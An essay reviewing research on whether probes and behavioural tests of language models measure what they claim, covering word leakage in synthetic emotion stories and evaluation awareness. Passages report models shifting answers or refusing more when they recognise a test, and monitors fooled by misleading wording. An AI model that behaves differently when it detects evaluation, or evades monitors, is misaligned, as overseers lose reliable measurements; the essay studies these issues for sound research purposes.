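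For the misleading test, GPT-5 wrote requests whose wording suggests a wrong answer to one of the questions. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests that answering requires looking up live data, but the request already contains the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled the requests without seeing the intended answers and checked them for ambiguity, and 220 passed.

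| Classifier | Main test (%) | Misleading test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Word counts | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and short strings of letters | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 |

*Sentence embeddings* are lists of numbers that a smaller language model computes for a whole text, so this baseline can reflect some context. Probes on three other models scored 92.5 to 94.8% on the main test and 58.2 to 62.3% on the misleading test.

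The drop of more than 33 points suggests that the probe was using cues that usually point to the right answer. But the misleading requests may be harder in other ways, and they come from a different author than the training data. Rewriting the requests without the misleading phrases would show how much of the drop those phrases cause, as deleting "emergency" did for a single prompt.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the question. On whether a request calls for changes to the world, the probe's accuracy fell only from 99.2% on the main test to 97.3% on requests meant to mislead about this. Word counts scored 79.5% on the same misleading requests. The probe seems to distinguish a request to do something from a mention of it. On the need for outside information, its accuracy fell from 97.3% on the main test to 72.7% on requests that targeted that question. On processing, it fell from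 97.3% to 67.1%, while word counts were right only 44.3% of the time, less often than a coin toss.

The remaining lead of about 22 points over word counts shows that the Llama probe uses more than individual words and short phrases. The probe has a similar lead over sentence embeddings, which makes better recognition of synonyms a less likely explanation. It could still be using more complicated patterns in the wording that none of the baselines captures. Choo and colleagues also acknowledge that the experiment does not show that Llama uses this information when it chooses a tool.

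The probe's lead over word counts doubled from about 11 points on the main test to 22 on the misleading test, but this doesn't mean that it handled misleading requests better than ordinary ones. Word counts fell 17 points short of a perfect score on the main test, and the probe closed 64% of that gap. On the misleading test, the gap was 61 points, and the probe closed 36% of it. The main test had hidden both the probe's advantage over word counts and its dependence on surface cues.

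The paper's title refers to the gap between the probe's accuracy and that of Llama's own answers. When Choo and colleagues gave Llama four solved examples and asked it to classify the main test requests in words, it got 68.0% right, compared with the probe's 94.0%. They describe the information as present in the model but not reliably expressed. However, the word counter, which has no access to Llama's activations, also beat Llama's answers, by 15 points. A classifier evidently learns a good deal about these categories from 1,600 labeled requests, so the gap can't all be due to knowledge that Llama fails to express.

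### What this means for monitors

When training and test texts came from the same source, probes beat vocabulary baselines by only modest margins: 0.03 in AUC on AXBENCH, 0.01 to 0.08 for sycophancy, and 9 percentage points in accuracy for emotions. McKenzie and colleagues' probe was clearly ahead on text from other sources, and Choo and colleagues' probes had larger leads on misleading text. These studies use different concepts, models and measures, so they don't establish a general rule for how the lead grows. Only Choo and colleagues give figures for the same probes and baselines on both ordinary and misleading items.

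The pattern shows why a synthetic test poorly predicts how a monitor will perform. Even if the probe and the word counter both score highly, the probe may be much better on other text. A probe with an AUC above 0.99 may also still respond to the word "emergency" on a door. A researcher can learn more by training the probe and the word counter on the synthetic examples and comparing them on real conversations, then on items whose vocabulary suggests the wrong label.

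How much a monitor's score on misleading examples matters depends on what the monitor is used for. Choo and colleagues chose every item in their test to mislead, so a score of 60% on it does not predict performance on ordinary traffic. But a user who wants to avoid detection can deliberately choose misleading words. McKenzie and colleagues' probe could fail on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering", and it scored a harmful request lower when the request followed a harmless one about planning a trip to Barcelona.

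Probes can also produce far more false alarms than correct ones when high-stakes conversations are rare. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, a million conversations would produce about 430 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter that takes little compute, and passing uncertain cases to a larger language model, which can interpret phrases like "emergency exit" in context.

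Real examples from the setting where the monitor will be used can also help. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding just 32 of them to the synthetic training data. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained on both real and synthetic texts did better than probes trained on the real examples alone.

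## Is it enough to forbid the concept's name?

The simplest defence against leakage is to tell the generator not to use the concept's name. Capable generators almost always follow this instruction, so it can remove most name leakage. But other words associated with the concept stay in the text, and Barenholtz has shown that they can be enough to identify an emotion. It is less clear how far this undermines what researchers have learned from stories generated this way.

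### From stories to emotion vectors

To study how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents 171 emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues used roughly 205,000 stories written under such a ban. A character in each story feels one of these emotions, but the prompt forbids the emotion word and "any direct synonyms of it". The story may convey the emotion only through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation.

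The researchers then ran the stories through the same model and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The *emotion vector* for guilt starts as a difference between two averages:

v(guilty) = average over guilty stories − average over all 171 emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, so the effects of words like "fence" largely cancel out. Words that appear more often in the guilt stories than in the others still have an effect.

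The researchers also wanted to remove patterns unrelated to emotion. They had Claude write neutral conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and found the main directions in which the activations for these conversations vary, p₁ to p_K, which together explain half of the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lies along these directions:

v′ = v − (v · p₁) p₁ − … − (v · p_K) p_K

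This step is unlikely to remove emotional vocabulary, because the prompt for the neutral conversations forbids emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors probably still reflect some quirks of the stories.

### What remains in the stories

Sofroniew and colleagues published sixty of the stories, five for each of twelve emotions. None contains its own label, but several contain near-synonyms. A calm man sits with "his posture relaxed", and a happy man's laugh is "surprised and delighted". Both "relaxed" and "delighted" are on the list of 171 emotions. A man in a loving story is "treasuring these quiet moments" with a dog, and a desperate scientist works "frantically". The "loving" vector most strongly promotes the output tokens "treas", "loved" and "treasure", and "relax" is among the top tokens for "calm". These associations are also common in ordinary text, so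 they may not come from the stories.

Stock descriptions are harder to ban. A character's mouth falls open in four of the five surprised stories. The word "steady" appears in three of the five calm stories, though it also appears in a surprised story and a frightened one, where characters grab something to steady themselves. Other gestures reveal less about the label. Characters wipe their sweaty palms on their jeans in two nervous stories, a guilty one and a desperate one.

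The five guilty stories are much cleaner, as none mentions shame, remorse, regret or a conscience. In one, a man has pawned the ring his grandmother gave him for his fiancée. In another, a man has falsified the records of a safety inspection he skipped, and a contractor nearly died. A reader infers guilt from what these people did, although a classifier might still learn to associate words like "falsified" with guilt.

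Hollowell (2026) checked the ban on a larger sample in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote another 205,200 stories from the same prompt, and Hollowell read 300 of them. None used its own label or an obvious variant, so the true rate is probably below 1%, though even 1% would be about 2,000 stories. The intended emotion was clear in 298 of the 300. One of the other two was supposed to show someone perplexed but showed guilt.

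This check didn't cover synonyms, and it's hard to decide which words count as synonyms because the list of emotions includes "afraid", "scared" and "frightened" as separate emotions. When Hollowell computed emotion vectors from the new stories with another model, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a similarity of 0.987, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

Automatic checks can also miss violations. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models represent style and emotion, describes a search that missed "bored", "boring" and "boredom" because it looked for "bor" as a complete word. Errors of this kind caused undercounts for seven of the study's twelve emotions.

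### What averaged word vectors recover

Barenholtz asked how much the remaining vocabulary reveals. Anthropic had not released its full set of stories, so he used an independent replication by Foluso Ogunlana, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one story for each combination of 12 emotions and 100 topics. Qwen broke the ban much more often than Claude. After Ogunlana discarded the stories that broke it, 41 to 91 of the 100 stories per emotion remained.

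Barenholtz kept 188 of the 709 remaining stories for testing. He compared directions built from the other stories with directions built from the emotion names alone, using three common collections of static word vectors.

| Word vectors | Directions from stories: AUC | Directions from stories: accuracy | Directions from names: AUC | Directions from names: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 41.5% | 0.75 | 27.7% |
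| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 48.4% | 0.78 | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51.1% | 0.80 | 31.4% |

The AUC measures how well each emotion is separated from the other eleven. When choosing among all twelve, a uniform guess would be right 8.3% of the time, and always picking the most common emotion would be right 11.2% of the time. The directions from names achieved roughly 75 to 80% of the improvement in AUC over guessing, and more than half of the improvement in accuracy over a uniform guess. Much of the signal therefore comes from words that ordinary text associates with the forbidden names.

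Barenholtz also tested this baseline on the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, where its average AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. Removing comments with emotion words from both the training and test data lowered the average only slightly, to 0.78 to 0.81. The commenters had been free to name emotions, but the names added little to what the baseline could detect from other words.

These results show that a probe could identify emotions in such stories from vocabulary alone, but not that Claude's emotion vectors work this way. Barenholtz didn't have Claude's stories or activations. He also didn't compare the word vectors with a language model's activations on Qwen's stories, so it is unknown how much better a model would do. Qwen may also have used more obvious vocabulary than Claude, even in the stories that passed the filter.

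For the replication, Hollowell ran stories by Claude through Gemma 2 27B, an open base model, and compared the resulting emotion vectors with human ratings of *valence*, how pleasant an emotion is, and *arousal*, how energised or agitated it is. Two thirds of the way through the network, the main pattern of variation among the vectors had a correlation of 0.72 with valence. The correlation was already 0.48 when computed from Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors the model looks up before it processes any context. For arousal, the correlation rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 deeper in the network.

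Fixed associations between words therefore account for a good deal of the pattern in valence but much less of the pattern in arousal. The comparison is between emotions, using averages over about 1,200 stories each, so it doesn't show how well word vectors would classify a single story by Claude.

### Numbers and steering

Sofroniew and colleagues had other evidence that their emotion vectors represent more than vocabulary. They wrote prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and the amount ranges from safe to dangerous. The vectors' activations changed with the number.

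Averaged word vectors can't account for this in the same way. Replacing "500" with "8000" changes the average by the same amount whatever the rest of the sentence says, whether the number refers to milligrams of a drug or steps walked in a day. Claude must combine the number with what it refers to. Barenholtz agrees that his baseline can't test these prompts.

The result still leaves some doubt about what the vectors represent. The researchers measured the activations just before Claude's reply, and report that activations at this point predict those in the reply. A dangerous dose calls for an urgent reply, so a vector that tracks the vocabulary of urgent replies might also activate. Claude would still have understood that the dose was dangerous, but the vector might represent the wording of the upcoming reply more than the concept of fear.

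The steering experiments test whether the vectors influence what Claude does. In the simplest one, Claude completed a sentence beginning "He feels", and adding an emotion vector to its activations made the matching emotion word more likely. A vector that only promoted emotional vocabulary would have the same effect. In another experiment, the researchers steered Claude while asking it "What just happened?" Claude didn't invent events from the stories, which suggests that the vectors don't encode particular plots, but they could still encode vocabulary.

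An experiment on preferences is more informative. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, and added an emotion vector to the activations for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard chess scale, a 212-point gain means that Claude would choose an activity about 77% of the time over one it had previously been equally likely to choose.

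Claude answered only "A" or "B", so the vectors couldn't succeed just by making emotion words more likely in the answer. Across 35 vectors, the size of the effect correlated with how well each vector had predicted Claude's preferences without steering (r = 0.85). The vectors evidently carry information that affects Claude's choices.

But if a vector combines a concept with its vocabulary, steering with it doesn't show which of the two makes an activity seem more attractive. To separate them, the researchers could have steered with directions built from lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and compared the effects.

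Barenholtz says that his baseline can't address the steering results, because an average of word vectors has no behaviour to change. He considers the steering experiments and the prompts with changing numbers the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself. His narrower objection is that a probe's ability to identify an emotion doesn't show that the model represents the emotion as more than a set of word associations.

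### Vignettes without emotion words

A stricter ban might leave less vocabulary for a probe to use. Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, tested this in *Whether, Not Which* with 96 short vignettes, twelve for each of eight emotions. Keeman wrote them without emotion words, phrases that express sentiment or descriptions of inner states, whereas Anthropic's prompt had allowed a character's thoughts and bodily sensations. One vignette about grief describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched, cold coffee, and a photo next to a small urn.

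Keeman trained probes on six small open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes separated the emotional vignettes from 96 neutral ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.999. Their AUC for identifying which of the eight emotions a vignette expressed was 0.93 to 0.99, compared with at least 0.999 on human-written texts full of emotion words. The drop was 0.046 to 0.066 for the smallest models and 0.011 to 0.019 for the others. Keeman concludes that models detect emotional content without needing keywords, but use keywords to some extent to identify the emotion.

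Other results support part of this conclusion. Keeman checked whether a probe had separated emotional from neutral vignettes only because the emotional ones were more vivid. Tested on 24 detailed but neutral narratives, the probe classified none as emotional. Probes trained only on texts with emotion words also did well on the vignettes, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.94, so they can't have learned only the emotion words.

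Keeman also claims to have ruled out the lexical cues a bag-of-words classifier could use. The evidence is a search for about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, and roughly 35 positive and 35 negative words. Most of the vignettes contained none of the emotion words. In the kitchen scene, the only match was "cold", which refers to the coffee.

This rules out detection by that list, but not by a classifier that learns from examples. The list contains words for feelings, while "urn" names an object. A word-count classifier trained on other vignettes about grief might learn words such as "urn" and "funeral". A classifier that uses averaged static word vectors could link "urn" to "ashes" and "funeral" even if "urn" never appeared in its training data. Keeman tried neither method.

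In Barenholtz's tests, averaged word vectors separated sentences about pain from control sentences much better than keywords did, and language models did better still, with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. The models also clearly separated pain from intense positive experiences, which the word vectors did poorly (0.66 to 0.71). Keyword searches had missed much of the signal in the vocabulary, but vocabulary didn't explain everything the models could do. The same may be true of Keeman's vignettes, and running the word vectors on them would be an easy check.

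The vignettes' topics could also reveal the emotion. Keeman chose three topics for each emotion and wrote four vignettes on each topic. For grief, the topics were bereavement, the end of a career and the end of a relationship. He trained the probes on four fifths of the vignettes at a time and tested them on the rest, without holding out whole topics. A probe tested on one bereavement vignette had therefore usually seen others and could have learned that bereavement means grief. Keeman separately tested whether activations group by emotion across topics. None of the 48 results was significant after correction for multiple testing, but with so few vignettes the test would probably have missed a real effect.

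In another experiment, Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into the models as they processed the vignettes. The intervention succeeded in all 17 pairs where the two texts expressed different emotions. The paper defines success as the answer moving towards the copied text's emotion, which would suggest that the intervention transfers a specific emotion. But Keeman thinks it transfers a general signal that something is emotional, which helps the model identify the vignette's own emotion. The result is hard to interpret without knowing which description is right.

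*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), a larger set of test items, pairs 192 vignettes without emotion words with 192 neutral versions that have the same characters, setting and length. With such pairs, a probe can't succeed through differences in setting or length, but it can still use the words that make one version emotional. For example, if the neutral version of the kitchen scene has no urn, the probe can use the word "urn" to tell the two versions apart.

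### When a different model writes the stories

Researchers have since reused Anthropic's prompt with other models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. They then ran both sets of stories through both models. This separates the effect of the model that writes the stories from that of the model whose activations they study.

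For each combination, they compared the two main patterns of variation among the emotion vectors with human ratings of valence and arousal. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer.

| Model under study | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.43 |

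The results for valence were similar whichever model wrote the stories. For arousal, the correlation in both models was about twice as high with Gemma's stories as with Apertus's. Since this was true even of Apertus, the difference isn't explained by each model handling its own writing best. A researcher who had used only Apertus's stories might have concluded that neither model represents arousal well.

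Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories contain more varied signs of arousal, such as physical reactions, but didn't analyse the texts. Length may also matter, because Apertus's stories averaged about 215 words and Gemma's about 144. Each emotion also has only nine stories, which cover at most nine of the 100 topics, so differences in topic don't cancel out as they do in Anthropic's design. The study therefore shows that the choice of generator can change the results, but not which words or scenes are responsible.

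Two generators can comply with the same ban and still write measurably different stories. If an emotion vector works only with stories from one of them, it has probably picked up patterns specific to that generator. A vector that works with both may still rely on vocabulary they share, since both models learned from large amounts of human writing, in which guilty people often confess and frightened people often tremble.

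In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built simulated witnesses for lawyers to practise questioning. They used emotion vectors to compare how the emotions of real and simulated witnesses changed during testimony. The average correlation was only 0.148, but this was higher than in any of the 1,000 comparisons with the order of events shuffled.

The real testimony comes from opioid lawsuits, and the researchers gave each simulated witness material from the same case. A witness may speak calmly about overdoses and deaths, but a vector that responds to vocabulary could still indicate distress, so some of the correlation might come from the subject matter. Vetticaden and colleagues call this analysis a proof of concept and recommend comparing the vectors with human judgments of how witnesses behave.

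### Which words are leaks and which are evidence?

One of Anthropic's published stories about desperation describes Marcus, who has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested. Barenholtz points out that the story avoids the word "desperate" but contains many words that often appear near it. These words also describe why Marcus is desperate, and a story without such reasons wouldn't express the concept.

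*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* has examples in which the connection is weaker. The researchers looked for features in a Llama model's activations that respond to particular emotions, then checked which output words each feature promotes. The confusion feature promoted "street", "city" and "sidewalk", the excitement feature promoted "festival", "concert" and "camping", and the boredom feature promoted "wait", "waiting" and "patience". The researchers concluded that these features represent scenes rather than emotions.

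One way to find leaks is to ask whether the emotion would remain if the writer changed the detail. A confused person on a sidewalk would be just as confused in a kitchen, so "sidewalk" is a leak if it helps to identify confusion. A festival is a typical reason for excitement, but only one of many, so a test with a festival in every excited story would also leak. Waiting with nothing to do is much closer to boredom itself. If Marcus still had his job and his wife and faced no arrest, he would have no obvious reason to be desperate, so the words for his losses are evidence of his desperation.

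A system can still use real evidence to answer correctly without understanding it. Suppose Marcus is instead a contented police officer arresting a man who has lost his job and his wife. Most of the words that suggest desperation remain, but Marcus is no longer desperate. A classifier that averages word vectors may give both stories similar scores, because it detects those words but can't tell whose situation they describe.

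The disagreement between Barenholtz and Sofroniew and colleagues is therefore partly about what it means to represent a concept. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their vectors encode "the broad concept of a particular emotion", which applies across many situations and behaviours. Knowing such a concept includes knowing which situations and behaviours go with it, and static word vectors capture some of this. Keeman cites a psychological theory that people use emotional vocabulary to construct categories such as guilt and anger. If that is right, the emotion words are also part of the concept, and a test without them leaves part of it out.

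But a broad definition also makes the claim easier to satisfy. If a concept is only a network of associations, averaged word vectors represent emotions too, though less well than Claude does. Someone who thinks Claude has something more needs a test that associations alone can't pass. Barenholtz recommends that researchers report how much better a model does than static vectors on the same items, and whether it does something different in kind or only makes the same distinctions more accurately. He proposes items in which the property conflicts with what the words suggest.

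Forbidding the name is enough to show that a classifier can recognise an unnamed emotion, but not that it infers what a character feels from what happened. Testing that requires sentences that keep the relevant words the same but change how they relate. "Daniel scraped his neighbour's car and drove away" gives Daniel a reason to feel guilty, while "Daniel's neighbour scraped his car and drove away" gives him a reason to be angry. The words are identical apart from the position of the possessive, so their average vectors are nearly the same. A classifier that consistently gets such pairs right must be using more than the words' separate associations.

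## What changes when the model being tested can tell what is tested?

Leaked words help a classifier recover a recorded label. A behavioural test has no label for the model to recover, but if the scenario makes it obvious that it tests honesty, for example, the model can give the answer people approve of. The score then shows that the model has learned the norm, but it may reveal little about how the model behaves when nobody has mentioned honesty.

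Suppose an agent has to summarise quarterly sales for a manager, and a spreadsheet error makes the figures look better than they are. One version of the item just asks for the summary. Another adds that the manager values honesty above everything else. Let *b* be the share of honest summaries that a model writes when it doesn't notice what the test is about, *n* the share when it does notice, and *r* the chance that it notices. Then

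score = (1 − r) · b + r · n

Suppose two models score 0.50 and 0.90 when they don't notice what is being tested (*b*), and both score 0.98 when they do (*n*). If neither ever notices, their scores differ by 40 points. If both notice 90% of the time, they score 0.93 and 0.97 overall, a difference of only 4 points.

### Volunteers who want the experiment to work

Psychologists first met this problem with human volunteers. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) uses the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to participants. These cues include campus rumours, the laboratory and the procedure. Anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the experimenter expects a change.

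Orne argued that volunteers want the study to succeed and try, mostly unconsciously, to be a "good subject". When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically asked why, whereas people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where. Other volunteers spent hours adding up random digits, even when written instructions told them to tear up each sheet after finishing it. These trials were informal, with three or four people per group, so they illustrate his argument more than they prove it.

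Recognizing what is being tested can shift a subject's behaviour toward the predicted effect or away from it. In one of Orne's earlier studies, the effect appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. But Orne suspected that cues work best when they are not too obvious, because a subject who is fully aware of what the experimenter hopes to see may lean the other way in an effort to be honest.

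### Job candidates who work out the criteria

In studies of hiring, candidates who were better at guessing what was being assessed also tended to get better ratings. *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work* (Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues, 2011) reviews such studies for interviews, personality questionnaires and assessment centres, where candidates perform simulated work tasks. After each task, candidates write down what they think the assessors were rating, and trained raters score these guesses from 0 to 3. The correlations between these scores and the candidates' ratings ranged from .23 to .49.

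Intelligence explains only part of this. It correlated between .20 and .30 with the ability to identify the criteria, and in several studies that ability helped predict ratings even after accounting for intelligence. One of these studies was Melchers, Klehe and colleagues' *I Know What You Want to Know*, which put 92 people through a simulated interview.

Some experimenters told candidates the criteria, which made the results less useful for predicting later behaviour. Scores from one assessment centre had a correlation of .62 with scores from a second when the first had not disclosed its criteria, and .34 when it had. In a flight simulation, ratings of how directive people were had a correlation of .43 with their own reports from the cockpit a year later, compared with −.02 when the criteria had been disclosed. A third study found a difference in the same direction that could have been due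 to chance.

Kleinmann and colleagues think that undisclosed criteria improve prediction because people who can read unstated expectations also do better at work. In one study, the ability to identify criteria correlated at .27 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. This explanation doesn't fully apply to language models. A model that behaves honestly because it detects that a test is about honesty will behave honestly in ordinary use only if it detects similar cues there.

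### Flattering answers to personality questionnaires

Questionnaires provide some of the clearest evidence that language models respond to the purpose of a test. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland et al., 2024) used a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits (extraversion, openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism). Models were given one to 20 questions at a time, with a new session for each batch.

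When GPT-4 was given 20 personality questions at once instead of one, its scores moved in the flattering direction by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. It scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness, for instance, and lower on neuroticism. Every model tested showed some shift, but going from one question to ten moved Llama 3's scores by 0.98 standard deviations and Llama 2's by only 0.18.

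Given five random questions from the survey, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified it as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. Asking more questions at once might also change answers for other reasons, such as a tendency to keep answers consistent. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had about the same effect on a single question as showing it five questions together, which supports the idea that recognizing the survey affects the answers.

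Paraphrasing the questions barely reduced the shift. Rewording all of them so that agreement indicated the opposite end of the trait cut the shift by about half, to 0.54 standard deviations, so a general tendency to agree with statements can't fully explain it.

These experiments date from 2023, and later models are very familiar with the questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four questionnaires. The models could reproduce items, identify how answers are scored, and adjust their answers to reach a requested score.

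Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a way to make a model's knowledge of what is being tested less useful to it. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one at a time, the ordinary format, the second instruction significantly improved the impression on all five traits for all nine models.

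The researchers then paired the same 60 statements. The two statements in each pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable, and the model had to say which one fitted better and by how much. With this format, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. A model can recognise this questionnaire as easily as the original, but knowing which traits people admire no longer helps it choose an answer. The method is harder to apply to honesty or bias, because tests of these often have to offer one option that is plainly more acceptable than the other.

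The pairs usually recovered the invented personalities less accurately than single ratings did, perhaps partly because they provided 30 answers instead of 60. Okada and colleagues still prefer single ratings when there is no pressure to make a good impression. Their experiment also measures how much models can improve their image when told to, which may be more than they do when nobody asks.

### The same task with and without its name

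*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) compares versions of classic psychology experiments that name the experiment with versions that don't. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a person judges which of several lines matches another after hearing a group of actors all give the same obviously wrong answer. In Bose's version, a language model reads the actors' answers in a transcript. One prompt presents the exercise as a routine group task, and another says it replicates the Asch conformity experiment. Each experiment also has a version with invented content, such as strings of symbols instead of lines, to reduce the chance that a model repeats a textbook.

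The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. *Conformity* is the share of answers that follow the group. *Framing* is how much more often the model picks a safe option when the prompt describes outcomes as gains instead of losses. *Anchoring* is how far an estimate moves towards a number mentioned beforehand, where 1 means all the way. *Sunk cost* is how much more often the model continues a failing project when the prompt mentions money already spent on it.

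| Effect | Content | Experiment not named | Experiment named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Textbook | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Conformity | Invented | 0.00 | 0.39 | |
| Framing | Textbook | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Framing | Invented | 0.02 | 0.79 | |
| Anchoring | Textbook | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Anchoring | Invented | 0.95 | 1.01 | |
| Sunk cost | Both | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Naming the experiment greatly changed the results for conformity and framing but barely changed the other two. It didn't affect conformity in two Llama models, which followed the group less than 1% of the time whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

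gpt-oss-120B often identified the correct line and then overrode that answer to agree with the group. This resembles the behavior of Orne's good subject more than flattering self-presentation, which would presumably have led the model to keep the correct answer. Naming a construct can therefore make a model look worse than it usually is.

Bose points out a simpler explanation, that the model may treat the word "conformity" in the name as an instruction to conform. Giving the task a wrong name would help distinguish the two explanations, but the study didn't try this. The unnamed textbook version also produced no conformity, so either the model didn't recognise a famous experiment from its structure, or recognising it was not enough to change the answer.

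*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) asked language models, in nine languages, to rate how morally acceptable certain actions in stories were. The ratings differed more between languages when the stories only hinted at facts about institutions than when they stated them. Stating the facts reduced the differences to the level found in stories about personal relationships with no institutional content.

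The paper's explanation is that explicit wording suppresses differences that appear when a story is ambiguous. But an ambiguous story also requires the model to fill in what happened. If it does this differently in Thai and in English, it is rating different events, and the disagreement need not reflect different moral views.

Making a scenario explicit usually means adding a sentence, and any added sentence could change the answers, whatever its content. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) controls for this. In the paper, models rate how much characters acted from each of four kinds of motive, including moral duty and self-interest. One version of a scenario about a Dr Bauer adds a sentence that states his motive, and another adds only that Dr Bauer "did this on a Tuesday afternoon". If the irrelevant sentence shifts the ratings as much as the stated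 motive does, the motive probably isn't causing the shift.

### Knowing that it is a test and knowing what it tests

A model can recognise that someone is testing it without knowing what the test measures. A multiple-choice question with a strict answer format looks like a test, but it could be testing almost anything. A prompt can also name the construct when no test is taking place, as when a real user writes "be honest, is this any good?"

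*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured how often models refuse requests when the prompt announces a test. Four models received the same requests in six languages, with different notes placed before them. The figures are changes in refusal rate compared with no note.

| Note before the request | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Formal safety evaluation, scored by a red-team review | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |
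| Safety team will review responses against usage policies | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| Responses are logged for service quality | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |

A safety score obtained under the first note would overstate how often these models refuse harmful requests in ordinary use. The extra refusals of harmless requests suggest that the models also became more cautious in general. The first note announces a safety evaluation, so it reveals both that the model is being tested and what the test is about. The results don't show how much each piece of information contributes. A note that mentioned an evaluation without giving its subject would better isolate the effect of revealing that there is a test.

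Hiding the construct makes it harder for a model to tell what is being tested, but not that it is being tested. A model that notices a scenario is artificial may still behave unusually well, or may guess the construct because so many published tests concern harm, bias or flattery. Scenarios must be realistic to keep the model from recognising a test at all, and a realistic scenario can still make its construct obvious.

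### A rule for hiding the group

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in how language models act when they play people of different races, gender identities or political views. They tried to hide what they were testing in hundreds of generated scenarios. GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios as everyday decisions between two reasonable actions, based on a US survey of how people spend their time.

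The main rule was that "a neutral reader" must not be able to tell from the text which group or kind of group the scenario tested. The instructions to GPT-5.4 banned group names, institutions that only one group uses, and familiar stereotypes. They also counted a new attempt as a failure if it produced a larger difference by making the group easier to guess. Under this rule, the researchers excluded a scenario about race that contrasted "exploring international foods" with "browsing local products".

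GPT-5.4 then played 20 invented people from each group and chose an action for each. The researchers kept a scenario if the groups' choices differed significantly. If they didn't, the generator could produce a new one, up to three times.

Two researchers checked compliance by reading the scenarios and actions without knowing whether each tested race, gender identity or political ideology. If both identified the tested concept correctly, they reviewed the scenario together. They reviewed 40 scenarios this way, some possibly because a researcher had flagged them separately, and excluded 26. Another three failed a coherence check, which left 506 scenarios.

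That result is reassuring, because two people guessing at random among three options would both be right one time in nine, or on about 59 of the roughly 535 scenarios. Unless the researchers often declined to guess, they could infer very little from the texts. Even so, some retained scenarios look doubtful. One that tests gender identity is about choosing between a crowded restroom nearby and a quieter one farther away, so a reader forced to guess would have good reason to say gender. A language model may also detect patterns that two people miss. Training a word-counting classifier to sort the 506 scenarios by what they test would be an easy additional check.

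The differences between groups were often large. In one scenario, all 20 very conservative characters kept a paper planner, while all 20 liberal ones used a shared digital system. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy, for example by waiting for an enclosed service window instead of using an open desk. Across 20 scenarios with a choice between formal and informal channels, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. In nearly half of all scenarios, every character in at least one group made the same choice.

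These figures don't show how common such bias is, because the procedure searched for it and discarded scenarios without it. The researchers also didn't correct the significance tests for repeated attempts.

The rule covers the scenario, but a separate prompt gives GPT-5.4 each character's group and the scenario's guiding question. GPT-5.4 uses this prompt to write a short description of each character before the characters make any decision. For the planner scenario, it therefore had to describe how a very conservative person chooses between a shared system and a self-managed routine. Much of the stereotype may enter in this description, and the later decision may simply follow it. GPT-5.4 isn't told that someone will compare the groups.

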